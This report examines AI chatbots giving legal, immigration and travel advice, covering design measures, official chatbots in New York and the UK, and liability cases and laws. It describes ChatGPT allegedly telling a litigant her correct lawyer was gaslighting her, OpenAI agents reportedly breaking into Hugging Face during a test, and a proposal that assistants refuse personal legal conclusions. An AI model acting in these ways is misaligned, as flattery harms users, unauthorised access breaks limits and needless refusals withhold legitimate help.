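An assistant can ask for the user's nationality, location or dates before it answers, which addresses two common problems: missing facts and rules from the wrong jurisdiction. In Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 test of leading chatbots on 22 questions, several presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Asking where the user lived would have avoided that.

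Without such a step, models often assume the missing details. Lou and Shin cite 2025 research in which models did so silently in 41.1% of cases.

*LexPilot* tested whether current models can do better when told to ask for missing facts. For each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, the researchers wrote two versions of a client's conversation, one complete and one without a crucial fact. Models had to predict the court's decision if they had enough information and ask a question if they did not. Claude Opus 5 was best at telling the two versions apart, scoring 0.72 out of 1, where random guessing would score about 0.5.

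Choosing the right question was also difficult. When the researchers required a question and allowed two attempts, Claude Opus 5 asked a relevant one that the client could answer in 74% of the incomplete cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 73%. In the remaining cases, a user would have answered questions without supplying the missing fact.

The models also produce questions when the user has already given enough information. The researchers accepted this drawback because an unnecessary question does less harm than a premature verdict. That seems right for a tenancy dispute, but someone who has to answer five questions about a museum ticket may give up.

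The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) added clarifying questions to GOV.UK Chat, its assistant for public services, after some people in a pilot received no answer because of how they phrased their questions. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the assistant now answers 88% of questions within its scope. GDS doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

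Developers could use a short form to collect the basic facts before a chatbot answers a question about entry rules, rather than rely on the model to detect missing information. This is possible because every trip calls for the same basic facts. Legal disputes vary too much for one form to cover them all.

### Abstention when unsure

Developers can have an assistant decline to answer some questions so that it doesn't invent details such as a visa fee, but it will also withhold some answers it would have got right.

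*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off with 8,920 factual questions, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a case. The researchers told small models to reply "I don't know" if they could not answer correctly. The best result came from SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal texts, when it was also given a few sample answers. Of the answers it gave, 81% were correct, up from 63%, but it declined to answer 40% of the questions.

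For every 1,000 questions, the instruction reduced SaulLM's wrong answers by 258, from 371 to 113, and its right answers by 140, from 629 to 489. That trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about 54% as much harm as a right answer does good, and wrongly telling a traveller that they need no visa easily does that much harm.

The same instruction worked badly on other models. Mistral declined only 6% of questions and improved by three percentage points. Llama 2 declined 83%, yet fewer than half of the answers it did give were right. The instruction works only if a model declines the questions it is likely to get wrong, and these two did not do so reliably. The models in the study are now old, so the experiment is useful mainly for showing the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and declining too many questions.

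*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested an assistant that searches a collection of documents. The test used three sets of 400 general-knowledge questions, with the passages containing the answers removed, so the assistant should have declined to answer. With an existing search method, it declined 76.7% of the time and gave an unsupported wrong answer 12.8% of the time. With a new method, it declined 82.8% of the time and gave an unsupported wrong answer 8.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, it gave the right answer even though the evidence was gone.

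The new method has the model search for exact terms. If several such searches find nothing, the collection probably doesn't contain the answer. A search for similar text nearly always returns something, so a question about Omani citizens might bring up a page about Emirati citizens, which the model might then use. Even with the better method, about one response in twelve was an unsupported wrong answer. None of the test questions had an available answer, so the results don't measure how often the assistant would decline a question it could have answered.

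### Answering only from approved text

A developer can also limit an assistant to a chosen collection of documents, such as a country's official immigration guidance. The system finds relevant passages, and the developer instructs the model to use only those. This keeps out scam sites, old travel blogs and other countries' laws. But someone has to maintain the collection, and the assistant can't help with anything outside it.

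The restriction reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on the EU's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. They counted an answer as faulty if it contained any claim that the expert-approved answer contradicted or did not support. The share of faulty answers ranged from 8%, for GPT-5 with a keyword search on the civil code, to 48%, for a small Llama model on the data protection law.

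Some of those unsupported claims may have been true, since the reference answer could be missing a correct detail. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradictions. This rate should never be higher than the broader one, but for GPT-5 on the civil code the strict rate is 17% and the broader rate is 8%, so the strict figures are hard to trust.

The search method made a large difference. GPT-5's rate on the data protection law was 20% with keyword search and 36% with search by meaning. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a test based on an Australian criminal law manual, also found that poor searches can lead models to invent more. Ordinary users may fare worse than these averages suggest. Das and colleagues generally found more errors on questions typical of citizens or officials than on those typical of legal experts, and questions with false premises were a particular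 problem.

Another approach is to train a model on the approved material, so that it answers without looking it up. *ImmigrationQA* did this for US immigration law in May 2026. Its creator collected 10,056 documents, mostly from official sources, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to turn them into 17,058 question-answer pairs. The creator then trained a small Llama model with three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on most of the pairs. The whole process cost about $29.

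On 101 test questions, each marked from 0 to 3, the trained model averaged 1.08. An older Llama model, more than twice the size but without this training, averaged 0.85. The results varied by topic:

| Topic | Questions | Trained model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel documents | 6 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| Visas for temporary stays | 8 | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| Asylum | 8 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Removal | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
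| Humanitarian protection | 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Training helped most with practical questions, such as what happens if someone submits pages from different editions of a form. It helped less when the answer required several steps of reasoning. One question asked what an officer should do after finding that an applicant had proved extreme hardship. The officer must still weigh the whole case before deciding, but the model answered that the officer should approve the application. However, the samples are tiny, and the gap on asylum is a single point on one of the eight questions.

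Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no special training, scored 1.52, and a quarter of its answers were fully correct. It also wrote the questions and marked the answers, which may have biased the results. Even so, the specialised model got full marks on only 17% of questions, so it is not fit to advise applicants.

Nearly half the training pairs in *ImmigrationQA* contained a detail that could change, such as a fee or a date. When a fee changes, the developer of a chatbot that uses search can update one page, but a model without search has to be retrained. The paper recommends adding search.

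### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot shows why an assistant shouldn't be trusted just because it is official. The city launched it in autumn 2023, as part of its wider MyCity digital project, to help business owners check local rules. The city promised trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

In March 2024 the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that New York City's AI chatbot was telling businesses they could break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, although a 2020 city law requires shops to accept it. The chatbot also suggested that landlords could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and it could not correctly state the minimum wage.

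Days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had kept the chatbot online. Eric Adams, then the mayor, promised to fix the problems. On a panel about the tool, Kevin Kim, the city's small business commissioner, had said of a wrong answer from an airline's chatbot, "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024).

The city then added a notice telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, even though the service was meant to tell businesses what the law required of them. The city also improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

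In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down. On the web page, the city now tells visitors that the test has ended and directs them to its main website.

Using official pages therefore did not guarantee correct answers. The public record doesn't show whether the system failed to find the right pages or the model misused them. But simple questions about tips and cash exposed the errors, so lawyers could have found them before launch by asking questions shopkeepers ask.

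### The UK government's assistant

The UK has been more cautious. GDS built its first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023, then ran two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. It opened the assistant to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 but did not announce it until 14 May.

GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the chatbot works. A model first separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that official guidance can answer. The system then searches gov.uk by meaning and gives priority to current, authoritative pages. One of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from the retrieved passages and links to them. Separate filters block inappropriate questions and check the response. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the assistant should give a partial answer or none.

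GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest test to 90%. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published government content, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. Assuming the 90% covers only questions the assistant answered, about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), 9% get a faulty or incomplete one and 12% get none. GDS also says GOV.UK Chat does better than popular consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no figures for those assistants.

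An outside test in May 2026 found accuracy below 90%, though with a much smaller sample. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which helps people who can't afford tax advice, asked the assistant common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the assistant correctly explained when bank interest requires a tax return, but said that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. The tax can apply, because the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value.

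LITRG also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to return their winter heating payment. The assistant began with a plain "No", but the answer depends on total taxable income, and anyone over £35,000 may have to repay. The assistant then suggested checking this, but a pensioner who also had £4,000 of rental income might have stopped reading at "No" and not realised they were over the limit.

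That reply also looks very much like advice, because it told one person what to do about one payment. Yet GDS's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), says the assistant "does not attempt to provide advice". GDS had built a step to catch requests for advice, but a question can ask for a personal conclusion without containing the word "advice".

So far GOV.UK Chat is small. In its first seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. The app had 563,000 registered users in May 2026, who have to opt in to the chatbot (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). In August, GDS still called the chatbot experimental and planned to start testing ways to offer it on the gov.uk website later in the year (*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026).

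Answers are also slow, taking 10.7 seconds on average. Users in the pilots were happier when GDS simulated faster replies, but GDS chose accuracy over speed.

A government also decides what its assistant may discuss, a limitation that better engineering can't remove. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), it initially contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions. Visa rules are less contentious, but anyone challenging a government decision should also consult a source outside the government.

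### OpenAI's rule on tailored advice

In late 2025 many people wrongly came to believe that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from answering legal questions. The belief arose from OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October. They prohibit using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved.

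This rule covered how customers may use the service, and OpenAI did not change how ChatGPT responded. According to The Decoder, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on medical AI, said that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but could still help people understand legal and medical topics. The restriction was not new either, as PPC Land, a marketing news site, described an archived copy from March 2025 with the same wording.

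A chatbot's description of its own rules needs checking like any other answer. ChatGPT itself spread some of the confusion when the immigration site Moving2Canada asked it to write an article about its limits. It dated the rule change to 29 November, although the site published the article in early November. It also claimed that it could not confirm whether a particular user qualified for a Canadian immigration programme.

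OpenAI has since made the clause clearer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, bar customers from building or offering AI tools that give *others* such advice without a suitable professional. This wording clearly doesn't cover a tenant asking about their own eviction, but it may cover a company selling automated immigration advice. Customers also may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. The custom chatbot that Crikey found in 2024, which had been told to act as an Australian immigration lawyer, would probably break this rule today.

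A separate rule requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in legal or migration matters. It could stop a business from letting an AI agent submit visa applications that nobody has read. These rules might keep some dangerous products off the market, but they don't correct wrong answers in ordinary chats.

### Should an assistant refuse personal legal advice?

Some lawyers want AI systems built so that they cannot go from giving general information to drawing a legal conclusion about one person's situation. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, a 2026 blog post, argues for such an "uncrossable threshold". Comparing a used car's warranty with those of 13 other dealers comes close to that threshold. The post accuses ChatGPT of crossing it by telling Graciela Dela Torre, the litigant at the centre of the insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI, that her own lawyer's advice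 was wrong.

Under the proposal, the system would refuse to give personal legal conclusions, however the user phrased the request. It would also record how it produced any answer on a legal question and show users what information was missing, such as which court's rules applied. The case for a fixed refusal is that a disclaimer leaves the dangerous answer on the screen. A refusal could have prevented the harm that Dela Torre's opponent alleges, and it would not depend on an anxious user noticing a warning.

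The main objection to refusals is that many people who ask a chatbot have no lawyer, so a refusal may leave them without help. Even *Designed to Cross* describes ChatGPT as the only legal resource Dela Torre could reach, although she had a lawyer she no longer trusted.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) offers an alternative, with the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. An answer that gives one deadline for every jurisdiction fails the paper's test. "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" also fails, because although it is safe, it doesn't help the tenant. A good answer explains the usual steps for requesting repairs and gives a deadline only after asking where the tenant lives and when they told the landlord about the problem.

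A fixed refusal would also be hard to build. Someone has to define a "personal legal conclusion", and software has to recognise one in ordinary language. GOV.UK Chat's answer about the heating payment came from a system designed to avoid advice. A stricter filter would catch more such answers, but it might also block personal legal conclusions that users need, such as telling Mery Caldass that, as a Spanish citizen, she needed an ESTA to fly to Puerto Rico.

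A narrower and more useful rule would be for an assistant to refuse to endorse steps that may be impossible to undo, such as skipping a hearing, dismissing a lawyer or letting an appeal deadline pass, and to direct the user to a court or adviser instead. It could still help a tenant write a letter about a £600 deposit. Most refusals would then occur where the user has a safer option, which is where the argument for access to imperfect advice is weakest. The rule would also be wrong sometimes, since a few people should dismiss their lawyer, but getting a second opinion first would only delay them.

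## Who pays when a chatbot's advice is wrong

The person who acted on the advice usually bears the loss. None of the stranded travellers is known to have recovered anything from the company behind the chatbot, and the travel insurance on Daniel Ross's credit card didn't cover visa problems. The law is fairly clear when a business's chatbot misstates that business's rules, but much less settled when a general-purpose assistant misstates someone else's.

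### Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied for the discount within a week.

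Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with this rule. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to a British Columbia tribunal that decides small disputes.

The decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they rely on to their cost. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, listed five things that Moffatt had to prove, and found all of them:

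1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because Moffatt was its customer.
2. The statement was untrue or misleading, since it contradicted the airline's own policy page.
3. The airline was negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, having no reason to think that one part of the website was more accurate than another.
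5. The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a description that news reports often attribute to the airline itself. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot.

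The airline also relied on its contract terms, but this defence failed because the airline did not give the tribunal a copy of them. A company that submitted a clear term might do better.

Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He made two $10 arithmetic errors, both of which reduced the award. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36. It also gives the bereavement price of the first flight as $474.23, although the parts add up to $464.23. Without these errors, the damages would have been $670.88.

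Courts do not have to follow the decision. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. Hedley (2024) called it low-level and thought its analysis superficial in a message to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Still, the outcome is unsurprising, since companies are normally responsible for the information on their websites. The case may not have involved a language model, since Moffatt's chat took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT and Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked.

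### Why a general-purpose assistant is different

Suppose Ross sued Google because its AI answer wrongly said that British citizens could visit Honduras without a visa. He could easily show that the answer was false and that he lost money, but the other three elements would be much harder to prove.

The tribunal found a duty of care because Air Canada was selling Moffatt a ticket. Google and OpenAI don't sell flights to Honduras, and many of their users pay nothing. A court might still find that they owe a duty, but it could not rely on the tribunal's reasoning alone.

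Negligence is harder to prove against the developer of a general-purpose assistant, because the developer does not set the rules the assistant describes. Air Canada wrote its own refund policy and could have tested its chatbot against it, whereas a general-purpose assistant answers questions about entry rules set by Honduras and every other country. One wrong answer does not prove that a developer was careless, because even a carefully built assistant makes some mistakes. A claimant would have a better chance with evidence that the developer knew about a particular error and did not correct it.

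Reasonable reliance is probably the biggest obstacle. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. A traveller who asks a chatbot about Honduras, however, can check the answer against a government page, and under the developer's terms, users should not rely on the chatbot alone. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, OpenAI told a court in 2026 that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's content as a substitute for professional advice.

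OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for users outside Europe, also warned that output "may not always be accurate". They capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under a term like that, someone using the free version could recover at most $100, well below the roughly $258 that Ross's mistake cost him.

Courts in the UK and the EU can disregard such terms if they are unfair to consumers, and a judge might give little weight to a warning that hardly anyone reads. But a claimant would have to win that argument before recovering anything.

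An airline's or visa agency's own chatbot falls somewhere in between. If it wrongly told a passenger that they did not need a visa, the passenger could point out, as Moffatt did, that the company was selling them something at the time. The company could reply that it does not set entry rules and that its conditions make passengers responsible for their own documents, as airlines' conditions normally do.

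Small losses also discourage people from suing. Moffatt paid $125 in tribunal fees to claim $880, and the decision came 15 months after the first flight. Suing a foreign technology company over one missed flight would usually cost more than the flight.

A user with a serious injury has more reason to sue. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Even if he wins, his case may not help a stranded traveller, because courts are generally more cautious about negligence claims for purely financial losses than for injuries.

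### How Graciela Dela Torre used ChatGPT

In the best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's legal advice, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in March 2026 over the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave the insurer's opponent, Graciela Dela Torre. Most of what follows is the insurer's account, taken from its complaint.

Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life through her employer, Nippon Express USA. Some news reports wrongly describe her as a former employee of the insurer. She filed a claim in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled. She sued, and the two sides settled on 2 January 2024. Nippon Life made a payment, and she gave up all claims connected with the policy. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring it again.

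A year later Dela Torre told her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied on 7 January 2025 that she had signed a release and the case could not be reopened. Nippon Life (2026) alleges that she uploaded this reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and that ChatGPT concluded he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

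If the account is accurate, ChatGPT agreed with a suspicion her question had already suggested about a lawyer who was right. However, the complaint only paraphrases the exchange, so it doesn't show how she phrased the question or whether ChatGPT added any caution.

ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), a federal rule that lets a court reopen a finished case in a few situations. Dela Torre filed it on 22 January 2025, two days before the one-year deadline for the grounds she used. One of those grounds covers misconduct by an opposing party, but her motion accused her own lawyers of pressuring her to sign a blank signature page. A lawyer would probably have noticed the mismatch.

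The judge refused on 13 February, finding that she simply had "second thoughts" about the settlement. By then she had started a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it.

The complaint lists 88 filings, including a subpoena: 31 in the first case and 57 in the second, after removing one duplicate entry. The total excludes the complaints she filed in the second case. One filing asked the court to make Nippon Life's lawyer prove that he had been injured, although the judge had already granted him extra time.

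Another filing cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* as a 2013 federal decision from South Carolina, but the citation leads to unrelated employment cases. ChatGPT gave the same false citation when Nippon Life asked it about *Carr*. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have attached a false court and date to a real case.

### Nippon Life's three claims

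Nippon Life makes three claims against OpenAI under Illinois law:

- **Tortious interference with a contract.** This means intentionally and unjustifiably causing someone to break a contract. The insurer must show that the settlement was valid, that OpenAI knew about it and induced Dela Torre to break it, and that the breach caused a loss.
- **Abuse of process.** This means using court proceedings for an improper purpose. The insurer alleges that Dela Torre filed documents to punish it and that OpenAI helped her.
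- **Unlicensed practice of law.** The insurer alleges that OpenAI, through ChatGPT, gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence.

Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants orders that would stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois. The insurer is unlikely to be awarded the full $10.3 million even if it wins every claim. The punitive damages it wants are 33 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation will be constitutional.

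The interference claim depends on what OpenAI knew and intended. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT. That argument treats text in one of a very large number of conversations as something the company knew. The complaint also shows that she wanted to challenge the settlement on 3 January, several days before she allegedly began asking ChatGPT for legal help, so ChatGPT may have strengthened her resolve but did not give her the idea.

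The insurer's stronger argument is that a person with no legal training and injured hands could not have produced so many filings without ChatGPT. This seems plausible, but it is awkward for the insurer to cite her injuries after stopping her benefits because it no longer considered her disabled.

The abuse-of-process claim does not require the court to decide whether a chatbot can practise law, according to an analysis in National Law Review. On that view, Nippon Life needs to show only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone else. But in its complaint, Nippon Life describes this liability as extending to people who *knowingly* took part, so foreseeable harm may not be enough.

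Nippon Life also argues that OpenAI's October 2025 policy against unlicensed legal advice was a late change that shows the company's complicity. That argument looks weak, because an archived March 2025 copy of the policy has the same restriction.

### OpenAI's defence and the insurer's reply

In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ, it argued that ChatGPT, as software, has no legal knowledge or skill to apply. It described ChatGPT as a research aid that improves access to justice. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use such a tool, and that the judges in her cases were the right people to decide whether her arguments had merit.

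Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI wants to hold two conflicting positions, that ChatGPT is good enough to help litigants but too mechanical to give legal advice. These positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since a law library also helps people who represent themselves and has no intentions. But a law library does not read a client's email and tell her that her lawyer is manipulating her, which weakens OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT with a tool.

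Nippon Life replied that ChatGPT's state of mind is irrelevant because OpenAI is the defendant. It argued that a company is responsible for its product and that OpenAI showed the necessary intent through the way it trained the model. The insurer also alleged that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. OpenAI does run automated checks for misuse, but a system that scans for dangerous requests would not necessarily alert anyone to a disability settlement.

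The two sides also disagree about whether software can intend anything. Nippon Life cited Stanford scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and plan in ways the law usually treats as signs of intent. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough and that intent depends on whether the AI "desired" the result.

The insurer then tried to use OpenAI's description of its own agents against the company. In July 2026, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal. According to Kalish, Nippon Life argued that this contradicts the picture of ChatGPT as a machine that predicts the next word. The contradiction may embarrass OpenAI, but the agents' behavior in that test is weak evidence of what ChatGPT did for Dela Torre in January 2025.

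The case was still pending when Kalish's article appeared on 9 October 2026. Dela Torre is not a party to it, so even if Nippon Life won completely, she would receive no money and would lose the help she has been using. A win also would not give users a right to compensation when they lose a case because of a chatbot.

### Whether software can practise law without a licence

Illinois has a very broad definition of the legal work that requires a licence. Its Supreme Court has included preparing court papers and "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. People may represent themselves, but that exception does not cover anyone who helps them.

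These rules have not always existed. According to Kalish, an 1842 New Hampshire law gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Illinois was stricter. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court refused to accept a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, saying the rule protected the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In the late 1800s, companies began competing with lawyers by doing legal work without them, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

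Nippon Life relied on the older Attorney Act, written for unlicensed individuals, although Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit. The court could therefore reject this claim without deciding whether a company that offers a chatbot breaks the 1917 law. The Attorney Act passage quoted in the complaint also punishes offenders for contempt of court, but doesn't mention compensation for an opposing party.

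The main argument for applying licensing rules to chatbots is that help that would be unlawful from an unlicensed person should not become lawful because software provides it. Kalish thinks that if a friend had advised Dela Torre as ChatGPT did, the case against the friend would be clear. Licensing also gives clients some protection that ChatGPT users lack when something goes wrong. A client can complain to a lawyer's regulator, and in England a solicitor must carry insurance that can pay for a negligent mistake.

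The main argument against treating a chatbot's legal advice as unlicensed practice is that people may represent themselves and use books and forms to do so. Courts have struggled to decide how the licensing rules apply to software. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people fill in wills and other documents, amounted to unlicensed legal practice. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software clearly labelled as no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeal court cancelled the ban on the program.

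Chatbots go further than *Quicken Family Lawyer*, which asked set questions and filled in set forms. A chatbot can discuss any dispute and recommend what to do next. When it applies the law to facts a user types in, it behaves much more like an adviser than a book. OpenAI can still argue that its users are not "clients" under the Illinois definition, because they have no professional relationship with ChatGPT and OpenAI tells them in its terms not to treat it as a lawyer.

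Licensing rules are also a poor remedy for wrong answers because they prohibit unlicensed legal advice even when it is correct, and permit bad advice from licensed lawyers. Strict enforcement would take away correct answers as well as wrong ones from people who can't afford a lawyer. The Stanford proposal that assistants refuse all personal legal conclusions has the same drawback. Negligence law suits the problem better because liability depends on whether someone was careless and whether this caused a loss, though a claimant would find it hard to prove either against a developer.

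The question matters less in England and Wales, where a similar claim could succeed only in restricted areas such as immigration.

### New York's bill on chatbots that pose as professionals

New York lawmakers have tried to address the question directly with Senate Bill S7263, which Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced in April 2025. It covers chatbots that act as doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals. The bill changed substantially in May 2026, so much of the commentary on it is out of date.

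The original bill would have held a chatbot's owner liable for any substantive answer that would count as unauthorised practice if a person gave it. According to the law firm Dechert, users could have sued for their actual losses and, if the violation was wilful, for their legal costs. A warning that the user was talking to a machine would not have protected the owner.

The New York State Bar Association's Committee on AI and Emerging Technologies backed that version in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but criticised its breadth. The bill also covered fields such as engineering and interior design, and the committee preferred to start with professions where bad advice most directly threatens people's health, safety or constitutional rights.

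Business groups objected more strongly. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) complained that a chatbot could break the law even if it had told users it was an AI and had never claimed to be a lawyer. The council also feared the bill could stop lawyers from using AI in their own work. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argued that courts would have to guess when information becomes unauthorised practice of law.

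The amended text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) gives the critics much of what they wanted. It forbids operators to "knowingly permit" a chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would break the licensing laws if a person did it. Operators still cannot escape liability by telling users they are talking to a machine. But they are not liable if a user deliberately gets around their safeguards, and the bill exempts developers that only license their technology to another operator.

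Under this version, an operator could be liable if its chatbot signs messages "Attorney at Law", but probably not if the chatbot only answers a tenant's question, however wrong the answer. ChatGPT's alleged help to Dela Torre would probably also fall outside the bill, because Nippon Life does not allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer.

The amendment also removed the user's right to sue. Only the state's attorney general could bring a case, for penalties of up to $15,000 a day and any other remedy the court thought appropriate. The bill's title still refers to "liability for damages", but the text no longer provides damages for the person who received the advice.

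The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, four days after the Assembly moved its matching bill, A6545, to the stage before a vote. LegiScan lists no vote in either chamber. Unless both pass the bill by the end of the year, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

Even if both chambers passed the impersonation bill, the governor could veto it. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 20 November Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate. She objected that it applied to all generative AI, including fiction and art, and might violate free-speech protections. The impersonation bill is much narrower, so the same objection would be weaker.

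### Other new American laws

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Few state chatbot laws would help someone who received wrong legal or travel advice. Dechert names laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee as the closest to New York's bill, but the bar association's committee describes the 2025 Nevada and Illinois laws as part of an effort focused on mental health.

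California enacted limits on AI in legal practice in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*. Judging by the headline, the limits appear to bind lawyers, so they would protect clients more than people who ask a chatbot themselves. New York's new chatbot law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October, concerns companion chatbots and children.

States can also use existing consumer protection laws. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Such laws focus on whether a company misled its customers, which avoids the question of whether software can practise law. A state could use them against a developer that advertised its chatbot's legal answers as reliable while knowing that the answers were often wrong.

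### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. That would remove one of the main obstacles facing someone like Ross.

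The directive, however, excludes purely financial losses, such as the cost of a missed flight. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. A traveller who loses €1,500 by relying on a chatbot's answer that no visa is needed therefore has no claim under the directive, and neither does a tenant who loses a deposit.

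Someone who was physically hurt might have a claim. If hikers had set off for the invented canyon in Peru and developed altitude sickness, their injuries would be the kind of damage the directive covers. They would still have to show that a false answer makes the software defective, which is uncertain because information is not a product under the directive's recitals.

A developer might use that distinction by comparing a chatbot's answer to a health tip printed in an Austrian newspaper. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The hikers could reply that a newspaper only carries advice, whereas a chatbot generates it, so a false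 answer is a failure of the software itself.

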